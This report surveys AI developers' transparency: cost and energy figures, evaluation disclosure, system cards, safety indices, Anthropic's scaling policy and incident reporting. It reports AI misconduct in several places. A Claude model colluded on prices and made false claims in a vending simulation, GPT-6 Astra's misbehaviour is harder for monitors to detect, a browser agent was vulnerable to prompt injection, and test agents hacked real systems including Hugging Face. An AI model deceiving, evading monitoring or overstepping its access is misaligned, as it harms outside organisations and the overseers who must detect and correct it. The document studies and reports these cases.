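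IBM's breakdown is especially useful because outsiders usually estimate only the final run, which was a fifth of IBM's total. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 also covers only the final run. The company multiplied its chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and said clearly that the result excluded earlier research and experiments. Many news reports still presented it as the full cost of building the model and compared it with American companies' entire budgets.

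The largest developers give at most a rough idea of what their models cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Neither said which expenses he was counting, so the figures can't be compared.

### Energy per query

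Since 2025 some companies have published how much energy a single request uses. Before that, the most widely quoted figure for ChatGPT was 3 watt-hours (Wh) per request, or ten times the energy of a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, guessed that a chatbot exchange probably cost ten times as much as a search. Someone then multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten. Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI and had been talking about cost, not energy, and the search figure was 14 years old.

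With no official figure available, this weak estimate became the standard one. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated it, while only five urged caution or called for better data.

Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh, but he didn't define an average query or explain the calculation. In August Google published a technical paper that put the median text prompt in its Gemini apps at 0.24 Wh, 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 0.26 millilitres of water. The energy figure includes cooling and idle machines kept ready in case demand rises. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 Wh.

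Google's method is much better documented than Altman's, but its figure can't be used to calculate Gemini's total energy use. Google didn't say how many prompts Gemini receives, and the figure excludes training, images and video. It is also a median, the middle value when prompts are ranked by energy use. If nine prompts used 0.2 Wh each and one long research task used 20 Wh, the median would be 0.2 Wh. Multiplying the median by ten would give 2 Wh, but the ten prompts would have used 21.8 Wh.

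Long or difficult requests can use far more energy than the published figures. Stanford HAI reproduces outside estimates for prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. They range from around 5 Wh for Claude 4 Opus to almost 22 Wh for GPT-5 on its high setting and 23 Wh for DeepSeek-V3.2. These estimates rest on assumptions about hardware and are not measurements. They don't contradict Google's number, because they describe longer exchanges than a typical chatbot question.

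OpenAI has come closer to revealing its total energy use, though in separate statements. It told Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's average of 0.34 Wh each, those prompts would use 850 MWh a day, or about 310,000 MWh a year. This estimate excludes training and use by businesses that access OpenAI's models through their own software, and it assumes that Altman's average covers the same prompts.

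Google publishes the total electricity use of its data centres, which was about 31 million MWh in 2024, but it doesn't separate AI from search, video and cloud storage. The public therefore has figures for one prompt and for the whole company, but no total for Gemini.

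## Evaluation results and system cards

AI developers publish more about how they test their models than about the data and computing power used to build them. Some also publish far more about safety tests than they did in 2023. But outsiders can seldom repeat the tests. Developers now publish less about some subjects, such as bias and environmental impact, and more about others, such as whether a model could help with weapons or hacking.

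### Test results in the 2025 index

Wan and colleagues scored whether each company lists what it tests for, publishes its results, and releases the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. They scored these steps separately for a model's capabilities, its risks and the safeguards against those risks. The table shows how many of the 13 companies earned each point in 2025.

| Subject | List | Results | Code and prompts |
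|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Midjourney was the only company that did not publish capability results, while just four companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, earned the point for risk results. A card published weeks after the model didn't count. Wan and colleagues think companies publish capability results because they help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue its developer.

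Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added to their models in post-training, and five of them explained which risk each safeguard was meant to reduce. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published measurements of how well their safeguards worked, so readers cannot tell what share of harmful requests the other companies' safeguards stop.

Five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they had hired to test for risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not.

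OpenAI and Anthropic scored much better on risks and safeguards than on how they built their models. Each earned three of the five points for risks and four of the five for safeguards. Meta earned one point for risks and none for safeguards, and Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI earned none for either.

### Train-test overlap

No company in the 2025 index reported train-test overlap to the required standard. A developer can measure it by searching the training data for long strings of words that also appear in the test questions, then comparing the model's scores on the questions it has and hasn't seen. If the model does much better on the ones it has seen, part of its overall score comes from memory.

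Some developers used to publish measurements of the overlap between test material and training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper did so in 2020, and reported that a programming error had left some test material in the training data and that retraining the model would cost too much. The GPT-4 report gave overlap figures for the exams used to test the model, and Meta's Llama 3 paper estimated how much overlap had raised the scores on individual tests. OpenAI did not meet the index's standard for o3, nor did Meta for Llama 4, so both appear to have stopped publishing this information. Many other developers had never published it.

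A correction by Anthropic shows how much readers depend on the developer for accurate evaluation results. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, some of them public. Anthropic at first wrote that the only ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on were the public ones intended for training. In the changelog to the model's *System Card* (2025), Anthropic corrected this and said it had also trained on the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of scores on those puzzles with scores from a semi-private set that it had not used in training. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but nobody outside the company could have made it, because the training data is private.

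### Reports on social impacts

The index's questions about testing changed too much in 2025 to show a trend. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It examines the reports that developers released with 186 models between 2018 and September 2025 for coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

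Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report with nothing on the subject scored 0, and one with a vague statement that the developer checks for a problem scored 1. A report with a concrete result, such as a percentage on a named test, scored 2 if it explained little about the method and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result. One person scored most of the reports, but two people independently scored a sample of 390 items as a check.

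Reuel and colleagues publish averages for each quarter. The yearly figures below are calculated from them, weighted by the number of models.

| Year | Models | All seven subjects | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
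| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Reporting on environmental impact fell most, consistent with what Luccioni and colleagues found using a different list of models. Reporting on bias fell by about two fifths. Reporting on privacy scored low throughout, so it had little room to fall.

Some of the decline could come from new developers that never reported much, so Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same developer. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT model, the first LLaMA and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. An employee of one commercial developer told them that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

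The average score for the 11 models released in the most recent quarter, July to September 2025, was 0.66, up from 0.28 in the previous quarter. Reporting on bias and sensitive content was better than it had been for more than a year, but environmental reporting did not recover and scored 0.18. Eleven models are too few to show that the decline has ended, because a quarter's average depends heavily on which companies release models.

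Reuel and colleagues also scored 248 sources published after the models' release, most of them by outsiders. Evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64 and those by developers 0.77. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so almost every study they found had something to report, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. But some information can only come from developers. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they can't find out what its data workers earned, and only 8% of developers' reports covered labour at all.

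The study's ranking of companies is very different from their ranking on the index's risk questions. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects and Meta 1.18, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic. One reason is that the averages include older models, for which Meta in particular disclosed more. Another is that the study left out biological weapons and similar dangers, which take up much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic scored zero for both environmental costs and labour, so a developer may publish a great deal about catastrophic risks but almost nothing about its effects on workers or the climate.

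### Tests for chemical and biological risks

Several developers now test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposed a standard for reporting these tests, with 28 criteria in six categories. Most of the criteria cover basic facts, such as how many questions a test has, who graded the answers and how well human experts did.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published all three reports before the standard existed. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then settled disagreements with the third. They let the companies object to the draft. McCaslin had led the work on the standard, so she was not a neutral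 judge of whether its criteria matter.

Some criteria didn't apply to some tests. The table shows the test on which each report did best.

| Model | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report was probably worse. Of the 23 criteria, 16 had been at least partly met by one or more of the three companies, which suggests that the other companies could meet them too. No company had met the remaining seven. For example, none of the reports included a sample test question, full details of how the developer had tried to get the model's best performance, or a description of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

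Missing details can mislead readers even when the published numbers are correct. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but not that the easier version might hide a difference between the models.

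Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other published work. Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and scored about the same, within the margin of error, on the other three. The comparison is rough, partly because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, but it gives a very different impression from Google's chart.

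Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether a high score means the model can recall facts or plan the steps of a project. The analysts accept that a developer might need to black out part of a sample, as OpenAI had done elsewhere.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

In 2025 three developers released prominent models without a system card or model card.

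| Model | Release | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Model card on 16 April, fuller report in June | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card, some test results on 14 May | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card on 20 August | None at release |

The public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro in early April, when Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it became generally available. The first card was six pages long. The detailed report that Reed and colleagues assessed was dated 27 June, three months after the release. When 60 British lawmakers complained in August, Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had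 examined its models.

OpenAI told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier. Johannes Heidecke, who ran its safety systems team, later argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published some of the model's results on a new web page for safety results.

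xAI drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic for releasing Grok 4 without a card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it published no results until August.

OpenAI's argument has some force. A full system card takes a lot of work, and the more capable o3 received one two days after GPT-4.1 came out. But businesses building products on GPT-4.1 had no safety results for a month. OpenAI and Google also decided for themselves which models counted as "frontier" or "experimental", so they could choose which releases needed a card and when.

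Google's delay in 2025 was a step backwards, because the company had published a technical report on the day it announced its first Gemini models in 2023. xAI's card for Grok 4 was late but still an improvement, because the company had earned no points for risks or safeguards with Grok 3.

Chinese AI developers rarely publish safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those models had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, not general claims of testing. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published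 tests covering hacking, biological risks and loss of control.

The 857 models average 95 per company, so they must include many minor versions, and American developers don't always publish cards for those either. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6% doesn't show how much the two countries differ.

### System cards for AI agents

System cards usually describe a model, but many people now use models inside agents that can search the web, edit files or make purchases. An agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A mistake that would only produce bad advice in a chat window could delete a customer's files if the model had access to them.

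For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public documentation on 30 prominent agents available by the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools (such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), five worked mainly through a browser, and 13 were platforms for automating office work. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from websites, papers and product demonstrations, but didn't test the agents themselves. At least one other researcher checked each entry. Developers then had four weeks to correct mistakes, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

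Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. The share was much higher for safety, evaluation and social impact, at 135 of 240 entries, or 56%. Office platforms were missing the most safety information (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%).

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (In one passage, the paper counts only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code.) The developers of 25 agents published no results from their own safety tests. The researchers found documented third-party testing for only three agents. By comparison, developers published capability scores for nine.

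Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the index. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page for an agent to follow. But the index team found no published safety tests of Comet itself, and in 2025 security researchers discovered several ways to attack it with prompt injection. HubSpot, a maker of business software, disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but not the firm's methods or findings.

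Agents' documentation has these gaps partly because different companies control different parts of the product. Nearly all the agents in the index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, often supplied by another company. When HubSpot builds on an OpenAI model, for example, it can't examine the model's internals, and OpenAI can't foresee everything that HubSpot's customers will connect the model to. A business that buys such an agent may find a detailed card for the model but nothing about the agent itself.

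The index is not evidence that developers have withdrawn information about agents. Most of these agents came out or gained their main abilities in 2024 or 2025, and the previous edition selected agents by different criteria and asked different questions. Most of the missing safety results were probably never public.

### How system cards have grown since 2023

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, published in July 2023, had fewer than 20 pages. Its system cards have since grown to 150 pages for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), 212 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and 232 for Opus 4.7 (April 2026). The last three page counts come from dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) and All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

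The newer cards also cover more subjects. The Claude 2 card consisted mainly of human ratings and scores on standard tests. The Opus 4.7 card also has results on alignment (whether the model pursues goals its developer did not intend), an assessment of the model's possible welfare, and checks against Anthropic's safety framework.

Some of the added material is unflattering. In one test, Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business and earned $8,017, well above the previous best of $5,478, but it also colluded on prices and made false claims. Anthropic published both the profit and the misconduct, which suggests that the card is more than an advertisement.

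OpenAI's system cards are shorter than Anthropic's. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, wrote in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's card for that model seemed "stingy" after Anthropic's recent ones. But page counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a long card may contain many capability scores and a short one may link to results elsewhere.

In the second half of 2026, both companies continued to publish safety documents for their main models, including findings that don't help sales. Some laws now require such documents at release, so publishing them is not entirely voluntary.

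| Model | Release in 2026 | Safety documents | One of the reported findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | System card dated 24 July | No new concerning alignment properties |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Early September | System card and a separate, redacted risk report | Strongest hacking abilities of any Anthropic model so far |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | System card and a shorter safety overview, both online | Harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol |

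Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 bases part of its safety case on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Readers also need Fable 5's card to check that argument. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty after recent incidents during hacking tests. It referred readers to its August risk report, but the public can see only an edited version.

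OpenAI's documents on Astra show that a system card can disclose a lot that outsiders can't check. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are internal, so nobody else can repeat the test. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect by observing the model. Astra may well behave better than Sol, but some of the drop in flags could also come from misbehaviour that the monitoring missed. To judge, outsiders would need to see a sample of the tasks and the model's responses.

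Even published test results are hard to compare between companies. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test for different things, and that when they report the same test they may have used different versions, tools or settings. The three had tried to make comparison easier with Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents system cards as a set of trading cards.

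Developers acknowledge some of these problems. In November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations for safety tests and warned that existing ones can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company said a result can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are made open. It asked developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their settings so others can repeat the tests. A year earlier, Anthropic had not met the index's standard for repeatable tests.

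OpenAI published a more useful kind of model card in the same month, when it released a much smaller system, a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card reports how well the classifier performs. Online platforms had relied on a handful of such classifiers whose makers published almost nothing about their accuracy. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that platforms can now use such a system more effectively and see where it needs improvement. One of the five writers, Margaret Mitchell, led the original proposal for model cards. A classifier with one task is close to what that proposal was designed for, and its accuracy is much easier to measure than the safety of a general-purpose model.

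## Safety promises and incident reports

AI developers have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and share information about serious problems. Researchers usually look for published evidence that a company kept these promises. When they find none, the company may have broken its promise or kept it without telling anyone. After an incident, researchers can sometimes check more reliably, because the victim can publish its own account.

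### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. The fourth edition (2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop and release AI. The index mainly measures safety, but its grades also depend on transparency because graders can only give credit for practices they know about.

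The institute's staff first collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used company documents, test results and news reports available by 3 June 2026. In April they had also sent each company a 35-question survey on subjects that companies seldom write about publicly, such as whistleblower protection and the independence of outside testers.

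Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. For example, if three experts gave a company one B (3.0) and two Cs (2.0 each) in a domain, its score there would be 2.33, a C+.

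The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can therefore see the evidence but not how an expert turned it into a grade, whereas in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) they can look up every point.

The information-sharing domain is the closest to the FMTI, but it covers more than disclosure. Some of its ten indicators cover whether a company publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model before each conversation), a specification of how the model should behave, and reports of serious incidents. Others cover whether the company supports safety regulation, whether anyone there endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company that publishes a great deal but lobbies against regulation could therefore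 get a mediocre grade for information sharing.

### The July 2026 grades

The table compares the grades with the 2025 FMTI scores. The Safety Index grades Google DeepMind and Alibaba's cloud division, while the FMTI scores their parent companies.

| Company | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, information sharing | FMTI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | 35 |
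| Google | C (2.01) | B− | 41 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 31 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | – |
| Alibaba | D− (0.87) | D | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D− | 18 |

The same three companies lead both indices. Anthropic is first in each, though not by much, and OpenAI and Google swap second and third place. The rankings differ most on DeepSeek. Among the eight companies in both indices, it is fourth in the FMTI and seventh in the Safety Index. DeepSeek earned FMTI points by publishing technical facts, such as its training hardware. The Safety Index has no indicators for such facts, and its experts gave DeepSeek Fs in risk assessment and safety frameworks.

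xAI moves the other way, from last of the eight to sixth. It has published a safety framework, for which the experts gave it a D, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have none. The FMTI also used older evidence, on models that most of these companies have since replaced.

Another difference is that a company can earn an FMTI point by disclosing something bad, whereas the same disclosure may lower its Safety Index grade. OpenAI, for instance, was the only company to explain how its outside safety testing relates to its own use of a new model. It said the testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The experts could hold this against OpenAI, but they couldn't hold the same practice against a company that hadn't disclosed it.

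The Safety Index does not include IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the FMTI, because it concentrates on companies with the most capable models. Together, the two indices suggest that the leading developers disclose more about safety than their rivals, but not that they disclose the most about AI in general.

### Companies that did not answer

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) completed the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and they ranked in the bottom four places. xAI had answered the survey in earlier editions.

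Their silence probably lowered their grades, but nobody can say by how much. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and must assume companies' official statements are true. In the survey, Meta and Google DeepMind did describe whistleblowing arrangements that they hadn't fully published, and the institute printed their answers.

Mistral objected to the survey's method, telling Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that its models have open weights, so the businesses that use them can build in whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair reply to questions about controls on a company's own service, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* that his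 staff had contacted the company "many, many times".

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers, including seven of the nine companies in the index, promised to publish a safety framework. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. Because these two had promised to publish the document itself, its absence is clear evidence that they broke their promise.

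The grades warrant more caution than the underlying facts. As Axios pointed out, the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its experts share its concerns. A panel with other views might have given higher grades for existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. But a panel's opinions don't affect whether a company has published a framework or answered a survey.

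### Weaker promises to pause

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors don't apply similar ones, and Google DeepMind has removed the pause commitments from its own. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

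The companies published the new versions, so they did not withdraw information. But the changes make later disclosures less useful, because readers can only check a company's conduct against a promise that is still in force and reasonably precise. The experts complained that the thresholds in most frameworks are not numerical, which makes it hard to say what test result would oblige a company to act.

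### Promises to the White House

An earlier audit covered promises that the companies hadn't written themselves. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what each company had published about them by 31 December 2024. Two of the four researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also led work on the FMTI, which uses a similar method.

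The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. One commitment became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. The researchers searched company documents by hand and with an AI search tool. As in the FMTI, they accepted only a company's own statements as evidence. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. This was a lower rate than the FMTI's scorers reached, largely because the White House's wording was so vague.

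On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights of a private model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so companies had promised to invest in security and guard against insider theft. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of cybersecurity measures for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. They did not find sufficient evidence of any of these for 11 of the 16 companies: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

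Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because just five companies earned any points and none earned all three points, so together they earned at most ten of the 48 available, or 21%.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, since only the commitment on public reporting, one of eight, required companies to publish anything. A company might also withhold security details that could help a thief, and some of the 11 hardly develop models of their own. But every indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, and a company can say that it has a programme to detect insider threats without revealing how the programme works, as Anthropic did.

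High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

The audit is a snapshot, so it can't show whether companies had become more or less open since making their promises. It is most useful for explaining why those promises are so hard to check. The White House obtained public commitments but set up no way of monitoring them. Wang and colleagues recommend that, in future, companies report what they have done about each commitment, for instance six months after making it.

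### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company, in September 2023. The company described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

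| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptable | Promise to delay only in certain situations, such as a clear lead over competitors |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Commitment for future, more capable models | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Set out for two levels of capability ahead | Set out for the next level only |
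| Safety goals | Broad standards for later models | Published list of specific, non-binding goals |
| Regular reports on overall risk | None | Every three to six months |

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

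The old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company is free to do that, so the addition doesn't restore the promise.

Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks without explanation. Anthropic may still test for them, but the policy no longer requires it to report on them.

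In return, the public gets two new documents. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic says it will report whether it reaches them. By April, the company said it had met two of these goals, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security.

The other new document, the Risk Report, covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks. The company has to describe each threat, the evidence on what its models can do, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. A system card for one model doesn't have to include such a judgment. Covering internal models is especially useful because a developer may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. If Anthropic decides that an internal model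 could pose significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to explain publicly how the model changes its assessment.

Risk Reports might also make Anthropic more candid. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason to stay quiet. The new policy lets it report a high risk and continue. Williams and Freund accept this argument but warn that a report admitting unacceptable risk won't attract as much attention as a pause would have.

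Anthropic still decides what to leave out of the public version. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic itself decides whether a report meets both conditions. The reviewer would see an almost complete report and publish a commentary that also covers the omissions. In late April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request reviews in other cases.

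Anthropic (2026) lists changes to its policy by date on a public page and has admitted some failures to follow it. In 2024, for instance, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Outsiders would probably never have discovered either failure. Such admissions make the company's account more credible, but they can't show that the list of failures is complete.

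Overall, Anthropic now promises less than it did but reports more. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more favourably, mainly because of the new reports. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

### What companies had promised about incidents

By mid-2026, companies had made few precise promises to report incidents. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that its safeguards don't address. Meta said it would update its published safety report on a model involved in a major incident. The institute found no commitments from xAI or Mistral. To comply with new laws, Anthropic had drawn up written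 procedures for telling the authorities.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses with other members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not say which members or what kinds of incident were involved. The arrangement may help the companies avoid each other's mistakes, but the public learns almost nothing from it.

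Developers had published much more about misuse by other people. The institute lists nine reports by OpenAI between February 2024 and February 2026, and three by Anthropic in 2025, on attempts to use their models for purposes such as propaganda and hacking. These reports are useful, but a report on what a developer's own agents did during a test is more embarrassing and may expose the company to legal claims.

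### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that the Anthropic incidents dated back to April and affected three organisations.

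The table gives the dates for these incidents. It is not a complete list of cases in which AI agents reached outside systems.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic (three organisations) | April or later | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
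| Meta | Before 26 August | Before 26 August | Between mid-July and 26 August | Meta |

Only the OpenAI case has dates precise enough to measure the delay. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended and reported it to the police, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI admitted this to Hugging Face ten days after the attack.

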